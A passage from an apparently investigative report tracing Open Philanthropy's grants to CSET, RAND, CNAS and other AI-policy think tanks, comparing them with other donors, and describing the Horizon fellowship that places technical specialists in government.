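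| $1 million to $9,999,999 | The Hewlett, McGovern, Musk and NobleReach foundations; Google.org; Craig Falls |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | The Diller – von Furstenberg Foundation |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | The Rockefeller, Sloan and Smith Richardson foundations; the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund; Effective Giving; the Rob Granieri Fund |
| $15,000 to $199,999 | Apple, Google Research, Leidos, Microsoft and Scale AI; Schmidt Sciences, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the National Science Foundation; the Chao family; one anonymous entry |
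| $2,500 to $14,999 | Domino Data Lab, Forterra, Nvidia, Richard Danzig, Timothy McDonald, one anonymous entry |

The companies on the list include chip designers, software firms and defense contractors, and the Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers. Most of the corporate gifts are small, but Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has given at least $1 million. Danzig, whose argument about superiority had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to fund CSET, is also a minor donor.

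Readers can't tell from CSET's current donor list how much more Open Philanthropy gave than other donors. In 2023, CSET listed Open Philanthropy alone in the band for gifts of $100 million or more, and the next band ran from $1 million to $6 million. A year later it relabeled the top band as $10 million or more, so a reader could now think that Open Philanthropy gave only slightly more than the second-largest donor.

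The bands are still enough for a rough estimate of CSET's dependence. If every other donor on the 2023 list had given the minimum for its band, Open Philanthropy's $105 million would have been 96 percent of the total, and if every one had given the maximum, 82 percent. The same calculation for the current list gives a range of 61 to 93 percent. The low end would require all six donors in the second band to have given almost $10 million each, which is unlikely, so the true share is probably much closer to the high end. (This assumes that Open Philanthropy has given nothing beyond the four grants.)

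Open Philanthropy is not among the donors CSET thanked for gifts made in 2025. Falls and Google.org gave $1 million or more each. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave between $100,000 and $999,999, as did Hewlett, NobleReach and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Apple, Leidos and Forterra gave less, and Nvidia, Danzig and two others gave less than $15,000 each. The annual list puts Forterra's 2025 gifts in a higher band than the running list gives for its total, so the small entries are best treated as approximate.

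The minimum total for these gifts is about $2.4 million, far below the $15 million a year that Open Philanthropy's grants could have supplied. The actual total may be several times larger, because the top band has no upper limit. The Hewlett Foundation, at least, was giving less than before. Its records show a one-year award of $275,000 in October 2024, compared with $1 million a year for CyberAI in 2019.

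Open Philanthropy was not among CSET's donors in 2025, but CSET may still have been spending its money, because the 2021 grants were supposed to last through that year. CSET had found other donors by then, including some of the companies whose technology it studies, but it had not yet had to show that these donors could pay for a staff of 50.

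## How gifts expanded RAND's technology security work

Jason Matheny became president of RAND in July 2022, sixteen months after he left CSET. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at his discretion. The funder's money had created CSET at Georgetown, but RAND was already 75 years old, had nearly 2,000 employees and was funded mainly by government contracts, so gifts could change only part of what it did.

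Open Philanthropy said it made the gift because Matheny's earlier work on technology and security had impressed it and RAND was well placed to use the money. It repeated this explanation almost word for word a year later, including a mistake in CSET's name. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the first CSET grant, recommended this gift. Open Philanthropy relied on Matheny even more at RAND than it had at CSET, because it let him choose the projects. Richard Danzig, whose argument about superiority had influenced the CSET grant, was on RAND's board of trustees in 2023, according to InfluenceWatch.

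### What a gift allows that a contract does not

The same funder had earlier paid RAND for a much narrower project. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring a report on the consequences of legalizing marijuana, but the legislature didn't fund it. State officials found $20,000. Beau Kilmer, a RAND researcher, thought a useful study would cost at least $123,000, and Good Ventures paid the remaining $103,000. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* explains the decision at length, considering whether a cheaper researcher would have done nearly as well and noting that RAND's rates seemed fairly high. The funder could ask such questions because it knew it was buying one report, on a subject set by law, due by January 15, 2015. Its gift to RAND in October 2023 was about a hundred times larger, and the public explanation for that gift is a few lines long.

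Like the Vermont report, most of RAND's work has a government agency as the customer. In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Jordan Schneider, *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, Matheny said that sponsors "own the question" and RAND owns the results. RAND's researchers often tell a client that it has asked the wrong question, and he estimated that they persuade the client to accept a better framing perhaps a third of the time. A contract therefore leaves RAND free, at least in principle, to reach its own conclusions, but gives it much less say over what it studies.

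Gifts let RAND study questions that no client has commissioned. RAND's *How We're Funded* says the organization uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients. The possibility of a developer losing control of an advanced AI system is a good example, since several departments would have reason to care but perhaps none would see it as its job to commission a study.

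Gifts also let RAND hire people before a client needs them. Matheny advertised a Technology and Security Policy Fellowship in the interview, saying fellows would choose how to spend about 80 percent of their time and spend the rest on analysis for policymakers. Few clients would pay for the time that fellows direct themselves. The fellowship is probably the "technology policy training program" that Matheny launched with the April 2023 gift, and he expected fellowships to help RAND recruit in AI and synthetic biology. RAND would then already have someone who could answer an official's urgent question about either subject.

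Gifts make less difference to what RAND can publish. In a 2021 fundraising notice on the *Los Angeles Times* website, RAND told donors their money helped it take on controversial topics and share its findings. Matheny said RAND probably runs more classified war games than any other think tank, and he counted them among its most valuable work, but outsiders can't read the results. RAND can more easily share a study it starts with a donor's money with Congress, companies and foreign governments at once. But it also publishes contract research, including a 2023 report on the metaverse from the division that runs a research center for the Department of Homeland Security.

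Some government money is also flexible. Schneider suggested that RAND was now more constrained than it had been in its early years, or than CSET had been. Matheny agreed that a smaller share of RAND's budget was unconstrained, but thought that in absolute terms RAND had at least as much unconstrained money as either. He credited foundations and ambitious projects for clients such as the Office of Net Assessment, which did long-range strategic analysis for the Pentagon.

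Discretionary gifts also shift power inside RAND. Its researchers mostly choose their own projects in what Matheny called an internal labor market, but the available projects depend on who is paying. A discretionary gift lets the president add projects that no client has requested. Researchers get the same freedom only if he passes it on, as he did with the fellowship.

Gift funding also removes some political protection. Matheny thought RAND had kept its credibility with both parties partly because most of its questions came from civil servants who stay in their jobs when administrations change. When RAND chooses a subject itself and a donor pays, it can't point to a civil servant who asked for the work.

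### The gifts and their totals

Open Philanthropy made seven AI gifts to RAND between April 2023 and September 2025, and the first six were for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists four uses for the largest of them, including RAND's graduate school and a new center to study China.

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Technology policy training program; research fund on technology and security |
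| October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Training program; research fund; graduate school; China center |
| April 2024 | $2,500,000 | Training program; research fund |
| July 2024 | $5,000,000 | Emerging technology initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2,500,000 | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10,000,000 | Canary, a project to test AI systems, over three years |
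| **Total for AI** | **$42,000,000** | |

The dates and amounts of the first gift and its smaller successor come from Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*, respectively. The amount of the July 2024 gift comes from Open Philanthropy's grants database, and the month comes from the record of the next gift, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. The May 2025 gift appears in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The evidence for the last gift listed is weaker because its source, Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), is a copy of an entry in the funder's database. Without that gift, the total is $32 million.

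Open Philanthropy reports that its biosecurity program made a separate gift of $14 million in 2023, also to be spent at Matheny's discretion. He used it for research on pandemic preparedness and for training people in the field. This gift and the AI gifts total $56 million.

Totals quoted in public arguments about RAND often cover only some of these gifts. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million the year before. His footnotes cite the April and October 2023 gifts, which add up to that amount. Cruz was asking about RAND's part in drafting President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and he also raised Matheny's seat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

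That figure is correct for AI in 2023, but the biosecurity gift would have raised the year's total to $30 million. By the time Cruz wrote, in September 2024, three more AI gifts had brought the AI total to $29.5 million. The $30 million and $29.5 million totals are close by coincidence, since they cover different sets of gifts and different periods. Looser press totals also need to be checked for which gifts they include, because a reporter who adds a biosecurity gift to one AI gift can arrive at a number close to Cruz's.

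The timing of the gifts matters as well as their size. CSET started with a five-year commitment, whereas RAND received its AI gifts one to nine months apart, and the records of the six discretionary gifts state no term. Open Philanthropy could therefore see how Matheny had used one gift before it decided on the next. This was prudent for the donor, but it makes Matheny's freedom to spend each gift as he liked a little less reassuring, because he presumably knew that his choices could affect the next one.

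His spending would not have surprised the donor. All the gifts came from its AI risk program, and all the uses it reported have some connection to technology or China, except perhaps the general support for the graduate school. But the records don't show what the two sides discussed beforehand, or how much of the October 2023 gift went to each of its four uses. Only the August 2024 gift went entirely to one center. The 2025 gift for Canary is closer to ordinary project money, because the record ties it to a specific piece of work.

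### The gifts beside RAND's revenue

Spread over the three fiscal years in which the gifts were made, the $42 million comes to about $14 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET averaged a similar amount, about $15 million a year, but made up a much larger share of CSET's budget. Open Philanthropy supplied more than 80 percent of the gifts CSET received up to 2023, while $14 million is about 3 percent of RAND's fiscal 2025 revenue, or about 4 percent with the biosecurity gift included.

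Philanthropy as a whole became much more important to RAND over the same period. The table compares fiscal 2022, the last year before these gifts, with fiscal 2025. All the figures come from RAND, but the 2022 figures are as InfluenceWatch reproduced them.

| Source of revenue | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | $272.9 million | $334.2 million |
| Contributions from donors | $14.2 million | $59.2 million |
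| Foundations | $18.4 million | $32.2 million |
| All other sources | $50.7 million | $44.1 million |
| **Total** | **$356.2 million** | **$469.7 million** |

Contributions quadrupled, from 4 percent of revenue to almost 13 percent, and accounted for about 40 percent of RAND's growth. Federal agencies still provided 71 percent of its revenue, down from 77 percent. (RAND gives its fiscal 2025 figures net of subcontracts and of research it started itself, so they need not match its financial statements.)

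Open Philanthropy alone can't account for most of this increase. RAND lists Open Philanthropy's money among unrestricted gifts, paid through the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages funds for donors. The two AI gifts in fiscal 2025 came to $12.5 million, about a fifth of that year's contributions, and some of that money was for later years. Other donors must have supplied most of the rest. Open Philanthropy may have encouraged some of them by giving first, but the figures can't show whether it did.

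Even so, Open Philanthropy had quickly become one of RAND's largest donors. In 2023, RAND's list of donors who had given more than $10 million over their lifetimes included the insurer State Farm and the family of Donald Rice, a former RAND president. Open Philanthropy's gifts for AI work alone exceeded that amount within six months.

Even with the gifts, RAND depended on government work and made cuts. In October 2025, a month after the fiscal year ended, RAND announced 192 layoffs across its offices, about a tenth of its staff, and said it wanted to return to the "staffing levels of a few years ago".

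A donor's share of the whole budget also understates how much the donor can matter to work on one subject. A gift of $6 million makes little difference to an organization with revenue of $470 million, but it can pay for many researchers at a single center. If Open Philanthropy stopped giving, RAND would survive easily, but the center might have to find new donors or shrink. Staff at a donor-funded center inside RAND may therefore be in much the same position as CSET's staff, although they publish under RAND's name and few people would describe RAND as dependent on one philanthropist.

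### The centers

RAND put its new work in a division called Global and Emerging Risks, whose first two centers were the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. Jeff Alstott, founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center, had worked at the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where Matheny also held posts. SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a short biography on a Singapore government website, describes the center's work as "policy R&D on technology competition and risks". Alstott's title at the science office had been Assistant Director for Technology Competition and Risks, so his subject at RAND was much the same. The Meselson Center worked on biological threats. Matheny's use of the $14 million biosecurity gift fits that subject, but Open Philanthropy's record of the gift does not name the center.

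RAND later built a single successor on the work of both, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Sella Nevo is its founding director, and RAND's *Staff* lists separate heads for AI policy, AI security, and biorisk and resilience. RAND names eight research areas. Three are biological:

- the misuse of AI in biotechnology;
- the early detection and containment of outbreaks;
- "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules, which might endanger people, animals and plants.

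The other five include the protection of advanced AI systems, the electricity AI needs, and the use of computing power as a policy tool. One team is developing AI analysts to do some of the center's research. RAND says that much of CAST's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors", so the center depends heavily on gifts, though it may also do some contract work.

Canary, which CAST runs with the nonprofit METR, comes closest to addressing the funder's original worry about accidents. METR tests what AI systems can do on their own, and RAND's *Canary* describes a plan to develop evaluations for new systems before companies release them. The project also covers deliberate harm, since RAND lists it under AI and biotechnology. Canary had large backers before the September 2025 gift. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million raised through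 the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to fund ambitious proposals. About $17 million of that was for METR, and most or all of the remaining $21 million was presumably for RAND. Open Philanthropy's $10 million may be part of the same commitment or an addition to it, so adding the two sums could count the same money twice.

The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, directed by Joel Predd, studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI), if built, would affect national security and relations between states. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports that the center has run hundreds of "Day After" games, in which officials, executives, academics and foreign partners respond to a global disruption caused by advanced AI.

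RAND has long used war games. Matheny told Schneider that he had asked Andrew Marshall, a strategist from RAND's early years, which of its innovations in method were most important. Marshall chose war games over deterrence theory and game theory because games made decision makers notice that their assumptions were unrealistic. If he was right, the new games may affect officials more than a report would, but the number of games is not evidence that anyone changed a plan after playing.

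This center is funded by gifts and by what RAND calls "income from operations", presumably RAND's earnings from its other work. Government contracts may therefore be indirectly funding research that no agency commissioned. RAND says donors have no influence over the findings.

The division also has a China Research Center under Jude Blanchette, evidently the one that Matheny supported from the October 2023 and May 2025 gifts. Some of a budget for AI risk therefore went to studying China. Open Philanthropy could have welcomed this, since working with opponents on safety, as Danzig had urged, requires understanding them. The same research can also help officials who mainly want to stay ahead of China. Because Matheny decided how to allocate the money, Open Philanthropy did not have to say which use it hoped for.

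In an interview with RAND, Matan Chorev, the division's director, described an argument that Danzig would have welcomed. He and a colleague, Salman Ahmed, had examined what states would need to turn AI into national power. They concluded that the United States and China would find it harder than they hoped to convert an AI advantage into geopolitical dominance, because both would still depend on other countries for resources, components and markets. They also expected emerging powers to fall further behind, since none of them has the chips, computing power, capital, talent and energy that frontier AI requires.

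## Other think tanks and other donors

Open Philanthropy committed about $161 million to CSET and RAND. Its grants to other security think tanks were much smaller and usually paid for one project or one researcher's work. Most of those think tanks had many other donors, including weapons manufacturers and AI companies, so they relied on Open Philanthropy less than CSET did.

### The grants to CNAS

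Open Philanthropy was supporting CNAS, which published *Technology Roulette*, four months before it funded CSET.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Outreach on technological risk, led by Richard Danzig |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on military AI, over 18 months |
| July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years |
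| Undated | $24,350 | Planning grant on AI governance |
| **Total** | **$5,792,031** | |

Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* dates the first grant to September 2018, three months after Danzig launched his report. The working group fitted his advice about cooperating with opponents. Open Philanthropy wanted experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. (The date of that grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security*.)

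The grant for Scharre, a CNAS researcher, has attracted more attention than its size would suggest. Open Philanthropy described its purpose only as "projects related to AI and security". Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) singled it out and noted that Scharre had since advocated licensing for advanced AI. That sequence is weak evidence that the money affected his views, because a funder worried about advanced AI would pick a researcher who already took the subject seriously. Judging the grant's effect would require knowing his views on licensing before 2020.

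The July 2022 grant makes up 89 percent of the total and averages $1.7 million a year. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* describes the grant's purpose in general terms, so CNAS could presumably use it for a whole program of work. Open Philanthropy's undated planning grant, for exploring possible AI governance projects, probably came first and helped the funder decide whether to make the larger grant.

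### Smaller grantees, including one on the right

Open Philanthropy made similar small grants elsewhere, and one very large one.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | September 2020 | $118,307 | Planning grant on AI accidents and technology competition |
| Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation | September 2020 | $67,000 | Planning grant on the same subject |
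| The same Stanford center | Undated, after the planning grant | $365,361 | Scenarios about AI and strategic stability |
| Carnegie Endowment | March 2022 | $597,717 | Matt Sheehan's research on international AI governance |
| Carnegie Endowment | April 2025 | $443,732 | The same project |
| Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) | June 2023 | $552,500 | Policy research and advocacy on AI safety |
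| FAI | July 2024 | $423,500 | "Exit grant" for the same work |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | 2025 | $11,510,081 | General support over two years |

The two planning grants of 2020 had the same title. Good Ventures' *Center for Strategic and International Studies* and Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation* both describe exploratory work on AI accidents "in the context of" technology competition. This was very close to Danzig's subject, so Open Philanthropy was trying to interest other security institutions in it. Stanford later received more money to study hypothetical scenarios. Longterm Wiki marks its entry for that grant as having failed a source check, so the amount is less certain than the others.

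Funding at the Carnegie Endowment went to one scholar's work. Open Philanthropy first supported Sheehan's project for two years, and Good Ventures' *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* records a second two-year grant, made through a request for proposals on responsible AI governance. This selection process was more open than the one used for the gifts to RAND's president.

The grant to IAPS, a think tank that works only on AI policy, is larger than all the other grants in these two tables combined. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists the think tank's subjects as AI policy and standards, international governance and "compute governance", meaning rules that work by controlling computing power. Outside CSET and RAND, Open Philanthropy gave more to this one specialist than it spent on persuading general security think tanks to take up AI. Its biosecurity program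 also funded specialists, including the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which received a two-year, $4.6 million grant in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is the right-of-center group on the list. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant to FAI paid for advocacy as well as research, unlike most of its grants to security think tanks. The second payment came thirteen months later. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* calls it an exit grant, which is a last payment to a grantee that the funder will stop supporting. Good Ventures did not say why it was ending its support.

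FAI was apparently not alone. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024) that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and wrote that it had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. He had noticed the gap while evaluating applications for another donor. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, gave a different account of the shortage, writing that other donors had millions of dollars available for right-of-center groups, "maybe tens of millions", but that his team had found only a few worthwhile opportunities after years of searching. Both accounts may be right, since Good Ventures could have withdrawn while Open Philanthropy's staff kept advising other donors.

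FAI's revenue grew after Good Ventures stopped funding it, from $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025, on preliminary figures (FAI 2026). Foundations and nonprofits supplied 56 percent of the 2025 money, industry and venture capital 31 percent, and individuals the rest. Several leading AI developers sponsored its annual gala. Good Ventures had left a few months before a Republican won the presidency, which was unfortunate timing if it wanted officials in the new administration to hear its concerns about catastrophic risk.

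### Tallinn, the foundations and Schmidt

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also gives to several of these institutions because he is concerned about AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants for him to make in 2025. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good more money would do at each applicant. Tallinn indicated how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator in much the same way. Software used these inputs to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the results.

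The process recommended $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $777,000 for FAI and $572,000 for IAPS, which together made up about 7 percent of the round. More than half of the money for IAPS was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The evaluators worked in three panels, and the one concerned with fairness recommended nothing for the three think tanks. Tallinn's donation to FAI was larger than either of Open Philanthropy's, so he partly filled the gap Todd had described. But it was only about 4 percent of FAI's revenue that year.

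Other foundations supported the same institutions for different reasons. Besides its CyberAI grant to CSET, Hewlett gave CNAS $100,000 in 2015, which Hewlett Foundation's *Center for a New American Security* describes as general support for bipartisan work on security policy. Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* mentions work on modernizing Congress and a podcast on political realignment. The overlap in grantees is therefore poor evidence that Hewlett and Open Philanthropy had the same goals.

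The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, also funded work on AI. In September 2018, the month of the Danzig grant, it awarded CNAS two years of support to study how AI would affect international security and stability. CNAS's work on AI therefore had at least two philanthropic backers from early on.

AI developers also pay for some safety research through the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. The fund has given money to CSET, but even at the top of the range CSET publishes, the gift is less than half of 1 percent of what Open Philanthropy committed.

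Eric Schmidt built a separate network. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and in 2021 he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. The project focuses mainly on American competitiveness in AI and other technologies. Schmidt also gives to think tanks that Open Philanthropy supports. He gave CNAS between $250,000 and $499,999 in the year to September 2024, and both he and his organization Schmidt Sciences have given to CSET.

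Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" as Schmidt, meaning that both paid for people in various influential places. That describes the method fairly, but the two donors had different worries. Schmidt's project starts from the competition framing, while Open Philanthropy began by warning security officials against overemphasizing competition. A think tank funded by both can't easily please both on that question, though it can publish work that each finds useful.

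### Contractors, technology companies and foreign governments

The best public dataset for comparison is the Think Tank Funding Tracker from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for a more restrained foreign policy. It adds up funding from foreign governments, Pentagon contractors and the US government since 2019. The table compares those minimum totals with Open Philanthropy's AI grants over the same period.

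| Think tank | Foreign governments | Pentagon contractors | US government | Open Philanthropy, for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | $18.5 million | $1.0 million | $1,737.5 million | $42.0 million |
| CNAS | $3.2 million | $8.1 million | $4.9 million | $5.4 million |
| CSIS | $2.2 million | $6.2 million | No more than $2.7 million | $0.1 million |
| Carnegie Endowment | $13.8 million | No more than $1.0 million | $3.7 million | $1.0 million |

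(The upper limits are the smallest totals in Quincy's top-ten lists, where the think tank in question does not appear.)

Quincy's totals are too low, for reasons it acknowledges. Many think tanks disclose gifts only in ranges, so the Quincy Institute's *All Donors* uses the minimum known amounts. *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article about the findings in Quincy's magazine Responsible Statecraft, reports that 30 of the 75 think tanks in the tracker disclose nothing about their funding. The tracker also leaves out foundations and individuals, so it does not include Open Philanthropy.

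Donations from technology companies are another gap in the data. Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) ranks Lockheed Martin fourth among contractors in 2024, with $492,000 across all the think tanks Quincy tracks. Amazon and Microsoft each gave at least $500,000 to CNAS alone in the year to September 2024, but neither is in the top four, evidently because Quincy doesn't count them as contractors. Anyone relying on the tracker would therefore miss much of the money from companies with a direct interest in AI policy.

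According to the donor list CNAS published for that year, eight donors gave $500,000 or more: Open Philanthropy, Amazon, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman, a Defense Department agency and three other foundations. Amazon, its cloud division, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia together gave at least $1.55 million, and Quincy's total for contractors in 2024 is $1.42 million. Open Philanthropy's average of $1.7 million a year was slightly more than either total, but both totals are minimums.

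The list also allows a rough estimate of Open Philanthropy's share. If it gave its average and every other donor gave the minimum for its band, it supplied 15 percent of the about $11.7 million CNAS received. The true share was probably lower, since many donors must have given more than the minimum. Open Philanthropy's share of foundation grants was larger. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which compiles tax filings, attributes $3.5 million of the $12.2 million in grants to CNAS between 2019 and 2024 to Good Ventures, all of it in the last two years. A little more of Open Philanthropy's money may have reached CNAS through CSET, which it largely funded and which gave CNAS at least $100,000.

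Open Philanthropy has been a minor donor to CSIS. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Amazon, Aramco, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX among the companies that gave $250,000 or more, which is at least twice the size of Open Philanthropy's one planning grant.

Think tanks that disclose their donors took at least $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from contractors in 2024, according to Quincy's figures. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and its AI gifts to RAND together averaged about $29 million a year, nearly as much as the $32 million from governments and contractors combined. The philanthropic money was unusual mainly because so much of it went to two institutions.

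However, a small payment for one report may matter more than a large general gift, so totals can mislead. In 2016, according to emails that the Intercept reported and Responsible Statecraft recounts, CNAS received $250,000 from the United Arab Emirates for a study of drone exports. Michèle Flournoy, then CNAS's chief executive, sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. CNAS's public report suggested that American reluctance to export drones pushed countries, including the Emirates, toward China. The payment would have been a small part of CNAS's income, but it funded work on a specific policy in which the donor had an interest.

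### Who pays for the AI work

These totals cover all of a think tank's work, so a minor donor to the institution may still be the main donor to its work on AI. CSET is the simplest case because nearly all its work concerns emerging technology. Open Philanthropy was clearly its main funder until at least 2023, when Politico described the center as funded "almost entirely" by it. Open Philanthropy is probably also the main funder of IAPS now, since its grant averages about $5.8 million a year, ten times what Tallinn's process recommended for IAPS in 2025.

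RAND as a whole depends on the government, but donors support much of the research at its AI center. Open Philanthropy is the largest recorded donor to RAND's AI work, with Tallinn a distant second. The Audacious Project's money for Canary may be larger than Tallinn's gift, but it is unclear how much its donors overlap with the others. People worried about catastrophic risk probably pay for most of the center's work.

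The funding of CNAS's AI work is harder to trace. No other donor is known to have given CNAS as much specifically for AI governance, so Open Philanthropy was probably the main funder of that program between 2022 and 2025. But CNAS doesn't publish how it divides general gifts among its programs, and some of the money from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Schmidt may also have paid for AI research. CNAS tells corporate partners that they gain access to its experts and "shape strategic policy conversations", which presumably include conversations about AI.

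Open Philanthropy was one of many funders of CSIS, the Carnegie Endowment and FAI, but individual projects there could still depend on its money. Its two grants for Sheehan's research came to about $300,000 a year and then $220,000 a year. The Carnegie Endowment could have replaced sums that small, but they may have covered most of his project's cost.

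## Paying for people through fellowships and loans to government

The Carnegie grants supported an established scholar. Open Philanthropy also paid for newcomers to policy, many of them technical specialists, to spend a year or two in a think tank, a federal agency or a congressional office. More senior people can enter government on loan from a university or nonprofit, as one CSET researcher did when he went to the White House. Fellows may write officials' briefings or help draft bills, whereas a report can only inform officials who read it.

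### How the Horizon fellowship began

Remco Zwetsloot, who had written with Allan Dafoe about structural risks, was on the team that launched CSET and helped hire its staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting many people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he knew of few programs where they could learn policy work. Open Philanthropy agreed to try out a fellowship. Zwetsloot had no legal entity, so he first ran it as a consultant, then co-founded a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, in 2022.

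Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows, who started work in the summer of 2022. That comes to about $191,000 per fellow, though the money also covered grants to some of the hosts and the cost of running the program.

| Type of host | Fellows | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and other nonprofits | 10 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment and Center for Health Security (two each); CSET; CSIS; Nuclear Threat Initiative; Center for Democracy and Technology |
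| Federal agencies | 3 | Defense Department; Department of Health and Human Services; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich; a Senate Commerce subcommittee |

Four of the ten think tank fellows went to CSET, CSIS or the Carnegie Endowment, which were also receiving Open Philanthropy grants for AI work. Paying a researcher's salary is in effect a grant to the host, so the grant totals somewhat understate Open Philanthropy's support. The difference matters most at CSIS, where one fellow's stipend for a year was nearly as much as its entire $118,307 planning grant.

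### From application to placement

The current selection process consists of written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). When Open Philanthropy advertised the program in a 2021 forum post, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship!*, it expected to give more weight to personality and communication than to knowledge of Congress and the agencies, which it thought was easier to teach. It also told applicants that "technology expertise" was a looser concept in Washington than in San Francisco, and that experience in health technology could usually count as relevant to AI or biosecurity.

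Training takes about ten weeks, mostly online and part-time. Fellows learn who the main players in policy are and how to write for them. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the program page for the 2023 group, listed seven to ten hours of work a week plus two weekends. Fellows bound for Congress instead had three weeks of full-time, paid training in Washington, run with help from an outside partner.

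Fellows then look for a host. Horizon staff discuss the options with them, introduce them to hiring managers and coach them for interviews, but fellows decide where to apply and hosts decide whom to take. In 2023, anyone who failed to find a host in time had to leave the program. All 15 finalists in the first year had found one, and the match rate is still nearly 100 percent. This is weaker evidence of demand than it looks, because a fellow costs the host almost nothing.

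During a placement, Horizon pays the fellow's salary and benefits, and the host directs the work. Placements last up to two years, and a fellow can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in government. In 2023, most fellows earned $105,000 and recent graduates earned $70,000. Zwetsloot did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary. The 2026 call, which Rutgers circulated, lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, so Horizon now seems willing to compete for more senior people.

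Open Philanthropy told applicants that fellows in Congress would research policy, prepare for hearings, educate members and draft legislation. Those in agencies would write policy documents, brief colleagues and coordinate with other offices. Some of this work has little to do with AI catastrophe. For example, one of the first fellows helped run the health department's program of free COVID tests and masks.

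Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable assessment for donors, found that everyone who had completed Horizon's fellowship was still in a policy or public service role. Its evaluators relied on interviews with several fellows and other people in the field, and thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with any confidence. People who apply for a policy fellowship presumably want policy jobs already, so some of them would have found one without Horizon. Open Philanthropy also counted some careers outside government as successes. In 2021 it expected some fellows to leave for AI governance jobs at technology companies or effective altruist organizations, where it thought their knowledge of policymaking and their "continuing social ties" would be useful.

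### Horizon's growth and its funders

In a job advertisement in early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 for 2026, its largest group so far. The three groups between the first and the latest must have averaged about 22. Larger totals, such as the more than 150 people in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, include other programs. In July 2026 Horizon also sought applicants for a separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) linked the fellowship to the security implications of the newest models and to the government's shortage of staff who understand them.

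Fellows in Congress get most of the attention but appear to be a minority. The Washington Examiner's late 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. If that count is complete, fewer than one in five fellows had gone to Congress. Others had worked at the Defense and Commerce departments, in the White House, and at think tanks including RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

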